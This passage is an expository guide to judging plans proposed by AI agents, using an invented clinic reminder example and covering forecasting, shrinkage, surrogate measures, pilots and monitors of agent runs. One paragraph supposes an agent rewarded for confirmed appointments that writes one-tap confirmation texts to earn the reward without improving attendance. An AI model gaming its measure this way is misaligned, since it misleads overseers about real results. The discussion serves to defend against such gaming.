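Rejecting every plan the critic objects to reduces the share of poor plans among those accepted from 40% to 18%, but the organisation would gain more by accepting everything. The critic stops 36 poor plans but also 42 good ones. Checking its objections more than doubles the gain compared with accepting everything, provided the checking is cheap enough. The reviewer would have 78 plans to investigate and could spend nearly $27,000 on each before the extra gain was used up.

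Objections that nobody can check, such as the one about patients ignoring the texts, are harder to handle. A reviewer who dismisses them all will approve some poor plans, but one who rejects a plan over any of them will approve few plans. Like the loss of confidence after a premortem, these objections are informative only if they are more common for poor plans than for good ones.

An organisation can measure how reliably a critic detects flaws by planting some. It could take 60 plans that experts have examined closely, each including a step in which staff correct phone numbers, and make two copies of each plan, one with that step and one without it. The critic reviews all 120 copies in random order, each in a separate session so that it can't compare them. If it objects to the phone numbers in 50 of the altered copies and 10 of the unaltered ones, it finds this flaw 83% of the time and raises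 a false alarm about it 17% of the time.

The critic will also raise other objections to the unaltered copies. Some may be right, since experts can miss a flaw even in a well-examined plan, so someone should check a sample before counting them all as false. The organisation could also repeat the test with different instructions. A critic told to name five faults has to do so even if the plan has fewer, while one told that "no serious fault" is an acceptable answer may raise fewer false alarms but miss more flaws.

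The alternative is to give the critic old plans with known results and count how often it objects to those that succeeded and those that failed. The model must not be able to recall the results from its training data. Luck also makes the critic look less discriminating than it is, because some good plans fail and some poor ones succeed. Suppose that 70% of good plans and 30% of poor ones succeed. The critic in the table would then have raised a serious objection to 74% of the successful plans and 82% of the failed ones. That is a difference of about eight percentage points, compared with the real difference of 20 between good and poor plans.

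By the earlier formula for comparing two planners, detecting the 20-point difference takes 59 good and 59 poor plans, which is feasible when the organisation knows which plans contain a flaw. Detecting the smaller difference takes about 440 successful and 440 failed plans. Testing with planted flaws therefore needs far fewer plans, but it only shows whether the critic finds the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant. Old plans can also contain flaws that nobody had thought of.

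## Comparing a plan with its alternatives and with past cases

A critic who finds no serious flaw in the clinic plan has not shown that the network should adopt it. Another plan might prevent more missed appointments for the same money, or the rate of missed appointments might fall without any plan. A reviewer who receives only one plan can easily consider whether it is good without asking whether it is better than the alternatives, including doing nothing.

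Suppose the network has 50,000 appointments a year and loses $60 on each one that a patient misses. This time it knows that a new bus line will open soon, which should bring the rate down from 20% to 18% by itself. The reviewer estimates the effects of four options:

| Option | Expected rate of missed appointments | Cost | Net gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 18% | $0 | $0 |
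| Send text reminders | 14% | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Correct the phone numbers, then send texts | 13% | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Have staff phone every patient | 12% | $130,000 | $50,000 |

Sending texts is a good plan, but correcting the phone numbers first gains $20,000 more. Phoning everyone produces the lowest rate but gains the least of the three plans. A reviewer who compared the texts with the present rate of 20% would estimate their gain at $140,000, which would wrongly include the effect of the bus line.

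A plan can also look poor and still be the right choice. If the rate were about to rise to 25%, a plan that only held it at 20% would save $150,000 before costs.

### Judging plans side by side

Seeing an alternative also changes which features of a plan people pay attention to. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked 69 students to imagine buying ice cream on a beach and to name the most they would pay. One serving was 7 oz in a 5 oz cup, so it rose above the rim. The other was 8 oz in a 10 oz cup, which left the cup partly empty. Some students saw only one serving and others saw both:

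| | 7 oz, overfilled cup | 8 oz, underfilled cup |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $2.26 | $1.66 |
| Seen together | $1.56 | $1.85 |

Students who saw only one of the servings offered more if it was the smaller one. Few people know whether 8 oz is a generous helping, but anyone can see whether a cup is full. Hsee's evaluability hypothesis is that people judging something alone rely on the features that are easy to evaluate, even if other features matter more. A second option lets them judge the difficult features by comparison.

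An earlier experiment is closer to the reviewer's problem. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) had 112 students set a salary for a programmer who would work in a language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written ten KY programs, while the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw only one candidate offered more to the one with better grades. Those who saw both tended to offer more to the one with more experience, though the second difference could have been chance (p = 0.1). Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many studies that found such reversals.

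The clinic plan's clear timetable is like the grade average. Its claim that texts will prevent 2,000 missed appointments a year is like the number of KY programs, because a reviewer can't tell whether 2,000 is a lot without something to compare it with. A second plan that would prevent 2,500 for a little more money gives the reviewer that comparison.

Judging options side by side isn't always more accurate. More ice cream is plainly better than less, so the students who saw both servings were right. But Hsee also describes a dispute between neighbours in which one settlement gave each side $500 and another gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800. Most people preferred the equal settlement when they judged one at a time and the unequal one when they saw both, and neither preference is obviously a mistake. A comparison also draws attention to whatever differs. If one agent forecasts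 a rate of 11% and another 12%, the reviewer may choose the first plan because of a difference that neither agent can justify.

### Scores and shortlists

If reviewers can compare plans more reliably than they can score them, experts should agree more about which plans are best than about what scores to give them. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, collected 3,109 expert scores for 307 product ideas that language-model systems had developed from patents. The experts rated up to six qualities, such as technical validity and market size.

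Hirota and colleagues measured agreement on the exact scores with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was often near zero. Among experts in language technology, it was 0.48 for market size but −0.23 for whether customers needed the product. The researchers then listed the ideas that each expert had scored above their own median. For pairs of experts, they divided the number of ideas on both lists by the number on at least one. These overlaps were higher than the alphas in many cases, and the researchers conclude that experts share some sense of which ideas are stronger.

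The two measures have different baselines for chance agreement, though. If two experts each picked half of the ideas at random, a quarter of the ideas would be on both lists and three-quarters on at least one, so the overlap would be 0.33. Some of the reported overlaps, such as 0.33 and 0.42, are at or only a little above this level, although one reached 0.71, which is well above it. The evidence that experts agree more on a shortlist is therefore weaker than it first looks. The experts also scored the ideas one at a time, and the researchers worked out the shortlists afterwards, so the study did not test side-by-side judgement.

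Some experts were clearly stricter than others. Their average scores differed considerably, especially for customer need and market size, so one expert's 2 may mean the same as another's 3. If one colleague scores the clinic's text plan and another scores the phone-call plan, the difference may only reflect how strict they are. The network can avoid this by having each colleague compare both plans. Even good agreement among the experts would not show that they were right, since the dataset has no sales figures or other results.

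### Why the best-looking plan tends to disappoint

Among several plans, the one with the highest estimated value is probably overestimated, because every estimate contains some error and a favourable error makes a plan more likely to rank first. Smith and Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

Let *v*ᵢ be the true value of plan *i*, and let the reviewer's estimate be *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ, where the error *e*ᵢ averages zero. No single estimate is biased. The reviewer picks the plan with the highest estimate, *w* for winner. Since *x*_w is at least as high as every other estimate, its average is at least as high as the average of any one of them, including that of the truly best plan. So

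average of *x*_w ≥ highest *v*ᵢ ≥ average of *v*_w.

The estimate for the winner is therefore too high on average, or at best right. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same result from Jensen's inequality, a general rule about averages, and relates the bias to overfitting in machine learning.

The size of the bias is easiest to work out when all the plans are equally good and the errors are independent and follow the standard normal curve, which has a standard deviation of 1. The winner is then simply the plan with the largest error. With two plans, the gap between the errors averages 2/√π, or 1.13, and the larger error lies half a gap above the middle, at 0.56. With three plans, the distance from the smallest error to the largest is always half the sum of the three gaps between pairs. It therefore averages 3/√π, or 1.69, and by symmetry the largest error averages half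 of that, 0.85. For more plans the calculation needs a computer:

| Number of plans | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Suppose each plan would cut missed appointments by four percentage points, and the errors in the reviewer's estimates have a standard deviation of three points. On average, the highest estimate will be about 6.5 points among three plans and 8.6 among ten. An agent can write ten plans with little more effort than three, and if the plans differ in quality, the extra ones are still worth having because one of them may be excellent. But the reviewer should trust the highest estimate less as the number of plans grows.

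The usual correction is to shrink each estimate towards the average for plans of that kind. If true values vary around an average *m* with standard deviation *τ*, errors have standard deviation *σ*, and both follow normal curves, then

corrected estimate = *m* + [*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)] × (*x* − *m*).

With *m* = 4, *τ* = 2 and *σ* = 3, the fraction is 4/13, or 0.31. A plan with an estimated cut of eight points then has a corrected estimate of 5.2. The reviewer doesn't need to correct further for the number of plans. The formula already gives the average true value of plans with that estimate, so picking the highest adds no bias. If the plans don't differ at all, *τ* is zero and every estimate shrinks to the average.

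Shrinking can change the order of the estimates, and so the choice of plan, only when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose a novel plan is estimated at nine points, with an error of four, and a familiar plan at seven points, with an error of one. The corrected estimates are 5.0 and 6.4, so the familiar plan is the better choice.

Whether to correct the estimates also depends on their purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction varies with the decision maker's aim. Uncorrected estimates can work well for choosing an option, but they overstate the chosen option's value. The clinic reviewer needs an accurate value because the network has to compare the winning plan with doing nothing. Researchers often neglect this overstatement too. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveys ten years of papers in *Management Science*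 and describes the problem as pervasive in work that estimates a model and then uses it to choose a policy.

### When one model writes all the alternatives

The errors in the table above are independent, but plans from one agent probably share some errors. If the agent believes that patients miss appointments because they forget, it may propose texts, phone calls, letters and an app, all of which remind people. A reviewer who accepts the agent's explanation will overrate all four. If patients actually miss appointments because they can't leave work, even the best of the four is a poor plan.

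Shared errors make the optimiser's curse look milder. Suppose the plans are equally good, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a pairwise correlation of *ρ*. The winner's average overestimate then falls to √(1 − *ρ*) times the figure in the table. If *ρ* is 0.75, the top-rated of ten plans is overrated by 0.77 on average. But the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of √0.75, or 0.87, and stays the same size however many plans the agent writes.

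This shared part raises or lowers all of the agent's plans equally, so it cancels out when the reviewer compares two of them, but not when the reviewer compares one with doing nothing. A long list of alternatives from one agent can therefore help the reviewer find the best reminder system without showing whether the network should have one. The list needs at least one option that rests on a different explanation, such as evening appointments, and the reviewer may have to get it from the staff.

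### Starting from what happened to similar plans

Past results provide an estimate that doesn't depend on the agent's explanation, and they can supply the average *m* in the formula. In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people underestimate costs and delays because they concentrate on the details of their own project (the inside view) and ignore how similar projects turned out (the outside view).

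The Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI turned this advice into a procedure, which the UK Department for Transport published as guidance in 2004. Reference class forecasting has three steps:

1. Choose a reference class, a set of similar past cases.
2. Find out how their results were distributed.
3. Place the new plan within that distribution, and adjust for specific differences.

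For the clinic plan, an obvious reference class is published trials of appointment reminders. The figures here are invented. Suppose the reviewer finds 12 trials in which text reminders prevented between 5% and 50% of missed appointments, with an average of 27%. The network needs to prevent 40% to reach its target, and only two of the 12 achieved that. Before looking at the plan's details, the reviewer might give it about a one in six chance of reaching the target.

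The agent predicts that reminders will prevent half of all missed appointments among patients who receive them. If the fraction in the shrinkage formula is 0.3, the corrected figure is 27% + 0.3 × (50% − 27%), or about 34%, which would lower the missed-appointment rate to 13.2%. The reviewer also knows that nearly every patient in the trials had a working phone number, while only 65% of this network's patients do. With that adjustment, reminders would prevent about 22% of missed appointments (0.65 × 34%), and the rate would fall to 15.6%.

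The last adjustment is reasonable because someone checked the phone numbers. An adjustment for something vaguer, such as unusually committed staff, would bring back the optimism the method is meant to remove. The 27% may be too high, because trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published and clinics in a trial often have researchers helping them.

### Does the method predict better?

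The method's estimates for the first project to use it were closer to the final cost than the planners' estimate, but still well below it. In 2004, planners expected a tram line in Edinburgh to cost £320 million, including £64 million for unexpected expenses. The engineering firm Ove Arup and Partners Scotland compared the line with past projects and gave it a 50% chance of staying within £357 million and an 80% chance of staying within £400 million. The tram opened in 2014, three years late, and had cost £776 million, or £628 million in 2004 prices.

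The outside view was closer than the planners' forecast, but the final cost was still 57% above the outside view's more cautious figure. That figure allowed for a 20% chance of an overrun, so one overrun can't refute it. The comparison is also rough because the project changed over the decade. The Netherlands, Denmark and Switzerland have since adopted versions of the method, which shows that governments find it useful but doesn't show how accurate it is.

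Machine learning allows a larger test, because researchers can run many similar experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records of changes to how a model was trained or run, from nine research settings. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of changes whose results it wasn't given, with and without records of other changes. They then compared its ranking of the changes with the ranking by actual results.

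Records from the same setting raised the average rank correlation across five settings from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test on five settings, records from other settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73. Among 13 models compared in one setting, the weakest with records (0.64) ranked the changes slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62). Past cases can therefore help more than a better forecaster, at least where hundreds of comparable results exist.

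### Which past cases count as similar

The Edinburgh forecast also shows how the choice of class can go wrong. The reviewers warned that their figures were probably too low, because the guidance was meant for projects at the point of deciding to build, and the tram was at an earlier stage, when more problems could still arise.

A plan belongs to many classes of cases. The reviewer could use all 12 reminder trials, only those with similar patients, or only this network's own past attempts to improve attendance. A narrower class is more relevant but contains fewer cases, so luck affects its average more. People can also choose the class that supports the answer they want, a habit known as reference class tennis. An agent could make its plan more likely to be approved by citing the two most successful trials as the closest match.

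Wang and colleagues also tested a simple rule that forecasts by averaging the results of the most similar past experiments, which is close to reference class forecasting with no adjustment. In four of five settings, the rule ranked changes better using records from the same setting than the language model did without records. When the rule used records from other settings, it did worse than the model in all five.

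In one example, the past cases resembled the proposal but not the starting point. The proposal was a new version of Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training. Versions of Muon had improved the results in most of the similar records from other settings, so the rule predicted an improvement of 0.018 on the researchers' scale. But this setting already used Muon, and the change made its results worse by 0.036. Without any records, the language model predicted a decline of 0.035. Similarly, trials at clinics that had never sent reminders would be weak evidence about a network whose receptionists already phone everyone.

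The reviewer can reduce the room for argument by writing down the class before looking up the results, then trying one or two others. Suppose reminders prevented 27% of missed appointments across all 12 trials but only 14% in the three trials whose patients mostly had jobs with fixed hours. The network would miss its target under either figure, so the reviewer can reject the forecast of 12% without deciding which class is right. If the classes supported different decisions, the choice between them would deserve more investigation.

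### Predicting which of two research ideas will do better

Recent research combines comparison with an alternative and experience of past cases to test whether anyone can tell, before seeing results, which of two research ideas will perform better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods, such as two ways to make a chatbot break its safety rules, from conference papers that had tested both on the same benchmarks. A forecaster read a description of each method, without results, and predicted which had won on more benchmarks.

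The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a program that searched for related papers. They also asked 25 specialists in language processing to judge 45 pairs, with five people on each pair and the majority deciding:

| Forecaster | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the search program but no special training | 1,585 published | 51.9% |
| Trained system | 1,585 published | 77.0% |
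| Experts, by majority | 45 published | 48.9% |
| Trained system | the same 45 | 64.4% |
| Trained system | 33 unpublished | 63.6% |

Other leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, also scored about 50% without special training. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, but their scoring rule makes that less certain. They asked each model about each pair of ideas twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted the answer as wrong if the model changed its choice. A model that guessed independently each time would score only 25%. A model that scored 51.9% and answered consistently on 70% of the pairs would be right on about three-quarters of those, so a preference for the first or second position may have concealed some skill in the untrained models.

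The experts answered each question once, so 50% is the right comparison for them, and they did no better than guessing. They spent about nine minutes on each judgement, and most had published on the topic. But on 45 pairs the system's lead is only seven correct answers, which could be due to chance. The researchers also used the same answers to identify the best expert on each topic, and even these experts scored only 60%.

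The 33 unpublished pairs came from the experiment in which researchers had carried out human and AI ideas. Each pair set a new idea against its baseline, the existing method it was meant to beat. The system got 21 right (63.6%), which is an encouraging result but not a strong one. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. Always choosing the baseline would have earned the same score if 21 of the new ideas had failed to beat it, and Wen and colleagues don't say how many failed.

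### Could the answers have leaked?

Wen and colleagues took several precautions so that the model would have to predict results rather than recall them. At least one idea in every test pair was published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search program could use only papers from before that date. The test on unpublished ideas is the smallest, but it has the least risk of recall because those ideas had never appeared online.

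A description can also reveal the better method indirectly, for instance if the better method always has the longer description. When the researchers added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, the system's accuracy barely changed. They also had a language model suggest features the system might rely on, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when such a feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. The system therefore relies on some of these cues, but they can't explain most of its accuracy.

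In May 2026, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan reported a larger study, with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 77.1% on their main test, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. They used the same strict scoring and put the score for guessing at 25%.

The descriptions left out results, names and dates, and no idea appeared in both the training and the test pairs. But the test ideas came from the same years and mostly the same leaderboards as the training ideas, so the model could have learned which kinds of method tended to win there. On 705 pairs from other fields, with results from 2024 or later, its score fell to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's 46.0%. The change in subject, the later dates and the inclusion of pairs with closer results could each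 have contributed to the drop, but it still suggests that much of the small model's advantage was specific to its reference class.

The model's training carried over to some extent. It scored 63.4% on the test pairs from Wen and colleagues' study, and a version that Mule and colleagues had trained to reason before answering scored 67.5%. However, that version's explanations were a poor guide to its skill. It sometimes justified a choice by saying the idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

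### Predicting experiments that nobody had run

Researchers can rule out leaked results by running the experiments themselves. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose changes to programs for eight small prediction tasks, such as estimating taxi fares. Five current models then predicted the score each change would produce. The researchers could use 269 of the 288 proposed changes. The tasks were old public competitions, so the models may have known which techniques usually worked, but they couldn't have seen these results.

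Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the actual changes. Kimi K3 did worst, with 69% correct and a correlation of 0.36. Under a simple statistical model, the idea that Claude Opus 5.5 ranked highest would achieve roughly 70% of the gain from the best available idea. The models didn't favour their own ideas, whereas GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers when it judged medical answers.

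The mix of ideas probably made the direction easier to predict. To get both good and bad outcomes, Bansal and colleagues asked for half the ideas to improve the score and the other half to look sensible but worsen it. Based on the success rates they report, someone who knew only which request produced each idea would have guessed the direction correctly about 74% of the time. The forecasters didn't have this information, but an idea's wording may have hinted at it.

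Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When the score moved by two units, Claude Opus 5.5 had predicted a move of about 1.2. A reviewer, however, sees the prediction first and needs to know how large the actual change will be. The published figures imply that a predicted change of one unit was followed by an average actual change of about 0.8 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 0.6 for Kimi K3. So although the forecasts looked cautious, they were too extreme given the information behind them, and anyone using them to choose a plan would still need to shrink them.

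## Accepting a plan in stages with dated predictions

So far the clinic reviewer has had to accept or reject the whole plan at once. They could instead approve a small part, see how that goes, and then decide about the rest. A wrong decision does much less harm if it commits only one clinic for two months.

### A pilot with a stopping rule

The network could start with a small trial of the plan. Suppose one clinic with 100 appointments a week sends reminders to half of its patients, chosen at random. A transport strike would keep patients in both halves at home, so the difference in attendance between them shows the effect of the reminders much better than a comparison with last year would.

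A stopping rule sets out in advance which results will end the plan. The network might decide to continue only if, after 700 appointments, the missed-appointment rate is at least four percentage points lower among the reminded patients. If reminders cut the rate from 20% to 12%, the pilot has about a 93% chance of passing. If they have no effect, it still has about a 9% chance. A seven-week pilot is long enough only because the hoped-for effect is large. Detecting a fall from 20% to 18% at the usual error rates would take about 12,000 appointments, or more than two years at this clinic.

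The network should write the rule before anyone sees results. Otherwise a manager who likes the plan can call a poor result a slow start and ask for another month. Frequent checking also makes it easier to mistake luck for success. If the reminders do nothing, a manager who tests the results at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first difference significant at the 5% level has about a 14% chance of a false positive.

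The order of the steps matters too. Correcting the phone numbers is a good first step because the corrected records stay useful even if the network drops the plan. Overbooking can follow because staff can undo it within days. If the plan also cuts receptionists' jobs to save money, the cuts should come last, because the people who leave may not come back.

### When a plan can't be split up

Some plans have no useful small version. For example, half a bridge carries no traffic. The builders can still do the surveys and design in stages, but if they stop during construction, they waste most of the money.

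Some plans work differently at full scale than in a pilot. If one clinic overbooks and too many patients turn up, it can send some to a neighbouring clinic. When every clinic overbooks, there may be nowhere to send them, so the plan can fail even after a successful pilot. Conversely, a shared waiting list for cancelled appointments may help little in a pilot at one clinic but a lot across ten.

A pilot also gives no protection if the first step is irreversible. If the plan begins by closing a clinic and selling the building, stopping afterwards won't bring the clinic back. In such cases the reviewer has to judge the plan before it starts.

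### Dated predictions and the Brier score

The reviewer can also ask the agent what should have happened by certain dates if the plan is working. These predictions are signposts with a deadline and a probability attached:

| Date | Prediction | Probability | What the network does if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | The booking software can send texts from every clinic | 95% | Looks for another kind of reminder |
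| 28 February | At least 95 of 100 randomly chosen phone numbers are right | 80% | Delays the pilot |
| 31 March | At least 80% of the pilot patients sent a text say they got it | 70% | Finds out why before adding clinics |
| 30 April | The pilot passes its four-point test | 60% | Ends the plan |
| 30 September | No clinic has had too many patients at more than 30% of its sessions | 70% | Reduces overbooking |
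| 31 December | Patients missed no more than 12% of December's appointments | 50% | Reconsiders the plan before renewing it |

Each prediction should be specific enough for two people to agree on whether it came true. "Staff will adapt well" is too vague.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how accurate such probabilities are. If *p* is the probability given to a prediction, and *o* is 1 if it comes true and 0 if it doesn't, the score is the average of (*p* − *o*)². Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Suppose the first, second and fourth predictions come true and the others don't. The agent's score is then

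(0.0025 + 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.25) / 6 = 0.24.

Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the agent did hardly better than that.

Six predictions are far too few to judge a planner, especially as one wrong phone list could make several of them fail together. A long run of scores can show whether the agent's probabilities deserve trust, but the reviewer also has to consider how hard the questions were. If the true chance of an event is *q*, the expected score is

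(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first part is the planner's error, which is zero when *p* = *q*, so an agent gets its best expected score by stating its honest belief. The second part depends only on the event, so an agent that picks its own predictions can score well by choosing near-certainties, such as the clinics opening on Monday. It is safer for the reviewer to write the predictions and have the agent supply only the probabilities.

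Even a fair score measures the quality of the forecasts, not the plan. Suppose one agent's plan has a 10% chance of reaching its target, another's has a 60% chance, and both agents know these chances. Their expected scores on that prediction are 0.09 and 0.24, so the agent with the worse plan gets the lower, better score.

### Early measures in place of the final result

Most of the predictions in the table can be checked before the final result is known. A surrogate outcome is an early measurement used in place of the result that matters. For example, the clinic might count how many patients confirm their appointments instead of waiting to see how many attend over the year.

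In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a surrogate can stand in for the final result. Let *W* be whether a person gets the treatment, *S* the surrogate, *X* what is known about the person beforehand, and *Y* the final result. *Y* must be independent of *W* given *S* and *X*. For example, if the treatment is a reminder and the surrogate is whether the patient confirms, then once we know *X* and whether the patient confirmed, knowing whether they got a reminder must not improve our prediction of whether they will attend.

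A single early measure rarely meets this condition, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They use older data that include both early measures and final results to work out how to predict the final result from the early measures. They then predict the final result for everyone in the new experiment and compare the average predictions for the treated and control groups. Suppose older clinic records give weights of 0.6 for a fall in the first quarter's missed-appointment rate and 0.05 for a rise in confirmations. If the plan lowers that rate by six points and raises confirmations by 20, the predicted fall in the missed-appointment rate over the year is 0.6 × 6 + 0.05 × 20, or 4.6 points.

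The method also requires that the early measures predict the final result equally well in the old and new data, a condition Athey and colleagues call comparability. Early data alone can't show whether either condition holds, because the old data don't record who got the treatment and the new data don't yet include the final result.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s whose long-term results were already known. In Riverside, the programme had raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They set this result aside and tried to recover it from the first few quarters, using records from three other places to build the index:

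| Quarters of early data | Early effect taken as the long-term effect | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so the early effect alone was misleading. The index was far too low after one quarter but close to the nine-year result after six. Nobody would have known that six quarters were enough without that result, so Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices that have worked for similar programmes.

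Companies use the surrogate index to decide sooner. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared the index with two-month results from A/B tests at Netflix, which give randomly chosen users different versions of the service. After two months, 79% of the changes that looked worthwhile on the index still did, but the index identified only 65% of the changes that the two-month results supported. Two-month results are an early measure of whether customers stay, so the study doesn't show how well the index predicts results years later.

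### A better heart rhythm and more deaths

In a well-known medical case, a surrogate measure improved while the outcome it was meant to predict got worse. Survivors of a heart attack who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing those beats with drugs seemed reasonable. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives.

The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient. By March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 people, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only these patients entered the main comparison, where the researchers randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. So every patient in the comparison had already shown the improvement doctors were hoping for.

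According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide (7.7%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped giving both drugs. Journal Watch reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

The extra beats were a sign of danger, but suppressing them did not remove it, and the drugs evidently did harm that the early measure didn't capture. Prentice's condition rules out measures that miss such harm. A reviewer who had approved the drugs because they improved heart rhythm would have caused almost five extra deaths for every 100 patients like these.

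A planner trained on an early indicator could learn to improve that indicator and nothing else, which the drugs' makers had not set out to do. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertising, where clicks may predict sales when the advertisements are informative, but clickbait attracts clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Similarly, an agent rewarded for confirmed appointments could write a text message that patients confirm with one tap without checking whether they can come. A second measure, such as attendance in the first month, would make it harder for the agent to earn its reward this way.

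Some evidence of this problem comes from business. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared policies for increasing revenue from customers over 18 months. A policy chosen to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the existing one.

### Reviewing a plan before and during execution

People can also step in while an agent is carrying out its plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this works better than reviewing the plan beforehand. In the study, 248 people used an agent built on GPT-3.5, by then an old model, for six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency, repaying a credit card and planning a trip to Japan. Three of the agent's plans were flawed and three were correct.

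Half of the participants could edit each plan before the agent started, and the others had to use it as it was. Within each half, some could check and correct every action as the agent carried out the plan. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right result.

Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, 79–97% trusted each flawed plan and 81–97% trusted each correct one. Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust more accurate, and it lowered the average quality of the correct plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8, depending on the task. Editing helped with one flawed plan, which had put two currency trades into a single step although the agent could carry out only one action per step. The agent never completed both trades without editing, but it did so for 10–13% of participants who could edit the plan.

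He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they had a clear structure and covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by comparing these plans with equally flawed ones that looked worse.

Some of the trust was also more reasonable than it seems. The researchers asked participants about the result but scored their answers by the quality of the plan, which often didn't match the result. When nobody intervened, the agent repaid the credit card correctly 78% of the time from a flawed plan, but completed the trip task correctly only 6% of the time from a flawless one, because it tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The trip figure rose to 23% when participants who had left the plan unedited could check each action.

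The trip was the only task in which checking the actions clearly improved the results. Across all six tasks, the agent succeeded 54% of the time when people only watched and 56% when they could step in at both stages, a difference that could be due to chance. Stepping in also took more mental effort. Still, the trip shows that checking during execution can catch a problem that people could not have found by working on the plan.

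### Warning signs in unfinished agent runs

An organisation could stop a run automatically if a program could tell early that it was going to fail. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on records of agents doing web, customer-service and computer tasks. When set to raise false alarms on about 10% of successful runs, it caught 56% to 93% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. They haven't tested it on unfamiliar tasks or agents. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found signs of failure in a model's internal activity after its first exchange with the task. They used these signs to end runs early while keeping a chosen share, such as 90%, of the runs that would succeed.

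Other studies suggest that useful signs of success or failure often come late. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents' confidence partway through long research tasks poorly predicted whether they would succeed, and having them retry after finishing worked better than interrupting them. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) found that only a few exchanges in a failed run were highly relevant to the failure, and these tended to come towards the end.

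An early warning may also show only that the task is hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tested a predictor that was given only the task, before the agent started. In about 84% of comparisons, it ranked a task that would succeed above one that would fail. That rate is within the range reported for systems that monitor the run. A reviewer could have used such a prediction before accepting the plan.

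Even accurate warnings can do harm if people or programs respond to them badly. In Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, a critic that was very good at recognising failing runs either undid the agent's last action or warned it that it was likely to fail. On one set of questions, these interruptions cut the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to below 39%. Let *p* be the share of runs that would fail without interruptions, *r* the share of those that interruptions rescue, and *d* the share of otherwise successful runs that they spoil. Interruptions help only if

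*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so interruptions would help only if more than 82% of runs failed without them. About 89% did, and in the full test one kind of interruption raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The estimate of *d* is rough because the agent succeeded at only about one task in nine without interruptions.

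Similarly, a clinic manager who changes the texts every time the weekly figures dip may spoil a plan that was working. However, these studies can't show which dips matter. They test for success soon after the agent finishes, so they provide evidence about whether an agent will complete its task but not about whether a completed plan will disappoint months later.

### Staging or a longer review?

The reviewer could also spend more time checking the plan before accepting it. For facts that already exist, such as how many phone numbers are correct, this usually takes less effort than a pilot. A pilot is better for finding out how patients will respond, which nobody can look up.

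In the earlier case, the plan had a 60% chance of success and would gain or lose $100,000, and checking the phone records was worth $20,000. Suppose the check costs $2,000 and a pilot costs $15,000, including the benefits lost by waiting. The pilot passes 90% of plans that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail, some of which pass because their effect fades only after the pilot.

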